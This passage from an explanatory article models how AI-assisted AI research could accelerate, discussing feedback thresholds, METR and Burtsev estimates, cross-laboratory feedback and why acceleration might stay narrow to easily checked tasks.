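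That conclusion is premature. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's additional contribution would be 1.2 times as fast as before. That contribution would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. But AI was already helping in the earlier period. If it was making progress 1.2 times as fast then, its total effect is now about a doubling. For the conclusion to hold, the pace would also have to last, and the 80 percent is only a guess.

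A speed-up of 1.7 times is consistent with very different estimates of staff productivity. If staff are 12 times as productive, progress rises with only about the 0.2 power of productivity, close to the power that fits Anthropic's system card. If Greenblatt's power of 0.55 is right, a productivity gain of 2.5 times, which is Kwa's estimate, would be enough to produce the same speed-up. The periods and starting points differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

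Forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that they were right to expect faster progress but thinks some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. In a post titled *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI has since rated a newer Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google's chief executive said AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. Neither the rating nor the remark measures how much faster AI research has become.

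In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the paper's calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimates make it more likely than not that the response was below the threshold in early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about its current level, because most are averages over a period when it was probably rising.

### A large speed-up that does not sustain itself

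AI progress can become much faster even if the three terms multiply to less than one. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, the product is 0.6, and a new generation of AI suddenly makes research effort five times as large. The laboratory then adds no more staff or chips, so only better algorithms increase its effort further. In a simple version of the model, where progress is proportional to effort and slows in proportion to the efficiency already reached, efficiency rises 18-fold in the first year, 3.7-fold in the second and 2.3-fold in the third.

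After three years, the algorithms are about 160 times as efficient, compared with 27 times if their efficiency had kept tripling every year. That is a large acceleration by ordinary standards, but it fades. The first year might matter more than the later slowdown to people who have to prepare for new capabilities.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold of one and shows that progress can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration, because just above the threshold each gain is only slightly larger than the one before. A laboratory can also progress quickly below the threshold by hiring more people and buying more chips, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether it is self-sustaining. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI helps with the next, and how much harder the next improvements are.

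Burtsev also includes the time it takes to build each new generation. With a feedback strength of 1.5 and six months per generation, an initial gain can grow at most 1.5-fold in six months, or 2.25-fold in a year. With three months per generation, it can grow up to fivefold in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats this time as crucial. It argues that progress can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

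Estimates for one company may understate the feedback in the whole industry, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose a 10 percent improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 6 percent there and 5 percent at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but the two together could, because their combined feedback has a strength of 1.1 (0.6 plus 0.5). Revenue can add to the feedback too, since better AI brings in more money to pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this revenue effect out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

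### Gains confined to work that is easy to check

AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, training depends on two processes, and AI helps improve only one. If each uses half the compute at first and AI makes one ten times as efficient, that process then uses only 9 percent of the total. Making it another 1 percent more efficient would cut total compute by about 0.09 percent, compared with 0.5 percent at first. The feedback weakens in proportion, so a strength of 1.5 would fall to about 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues call an episode in which feedback fades this way a growth spurt.

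Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made several similar gains on its own, as part of work to run OpenAI's models more efficiently. Such changes are good tasks for AI because they are quick to test, unlike a new model design.

Inference that uses less compute can still strengthen the feedback, because the same chips can then run more copies of the AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues add this as a separate loop and show that it could push the total past the threshold even when the main loop is below it on its own. They think this added loop is weak now because returns to spending on agents fell quickly in METR's speedrun experiment.

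Acceleration could also raise some capabilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. If better algorithms keep improving the narrow capabilities but add less and less to the broad ones, AI could get better at AI research at an increasing rate without a similar acceleration elsewhere. Broad capabilities might depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, such as records of how people handle unclear problems at work.

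The ECI relies largely on tasks that a program can check, so laboratories could cross the 15 percent threshold on the index while AI's judgement in messier work improved at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with fast progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in less self-contained fields. But a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and the shortage of data would then limit broad capabilities much less.
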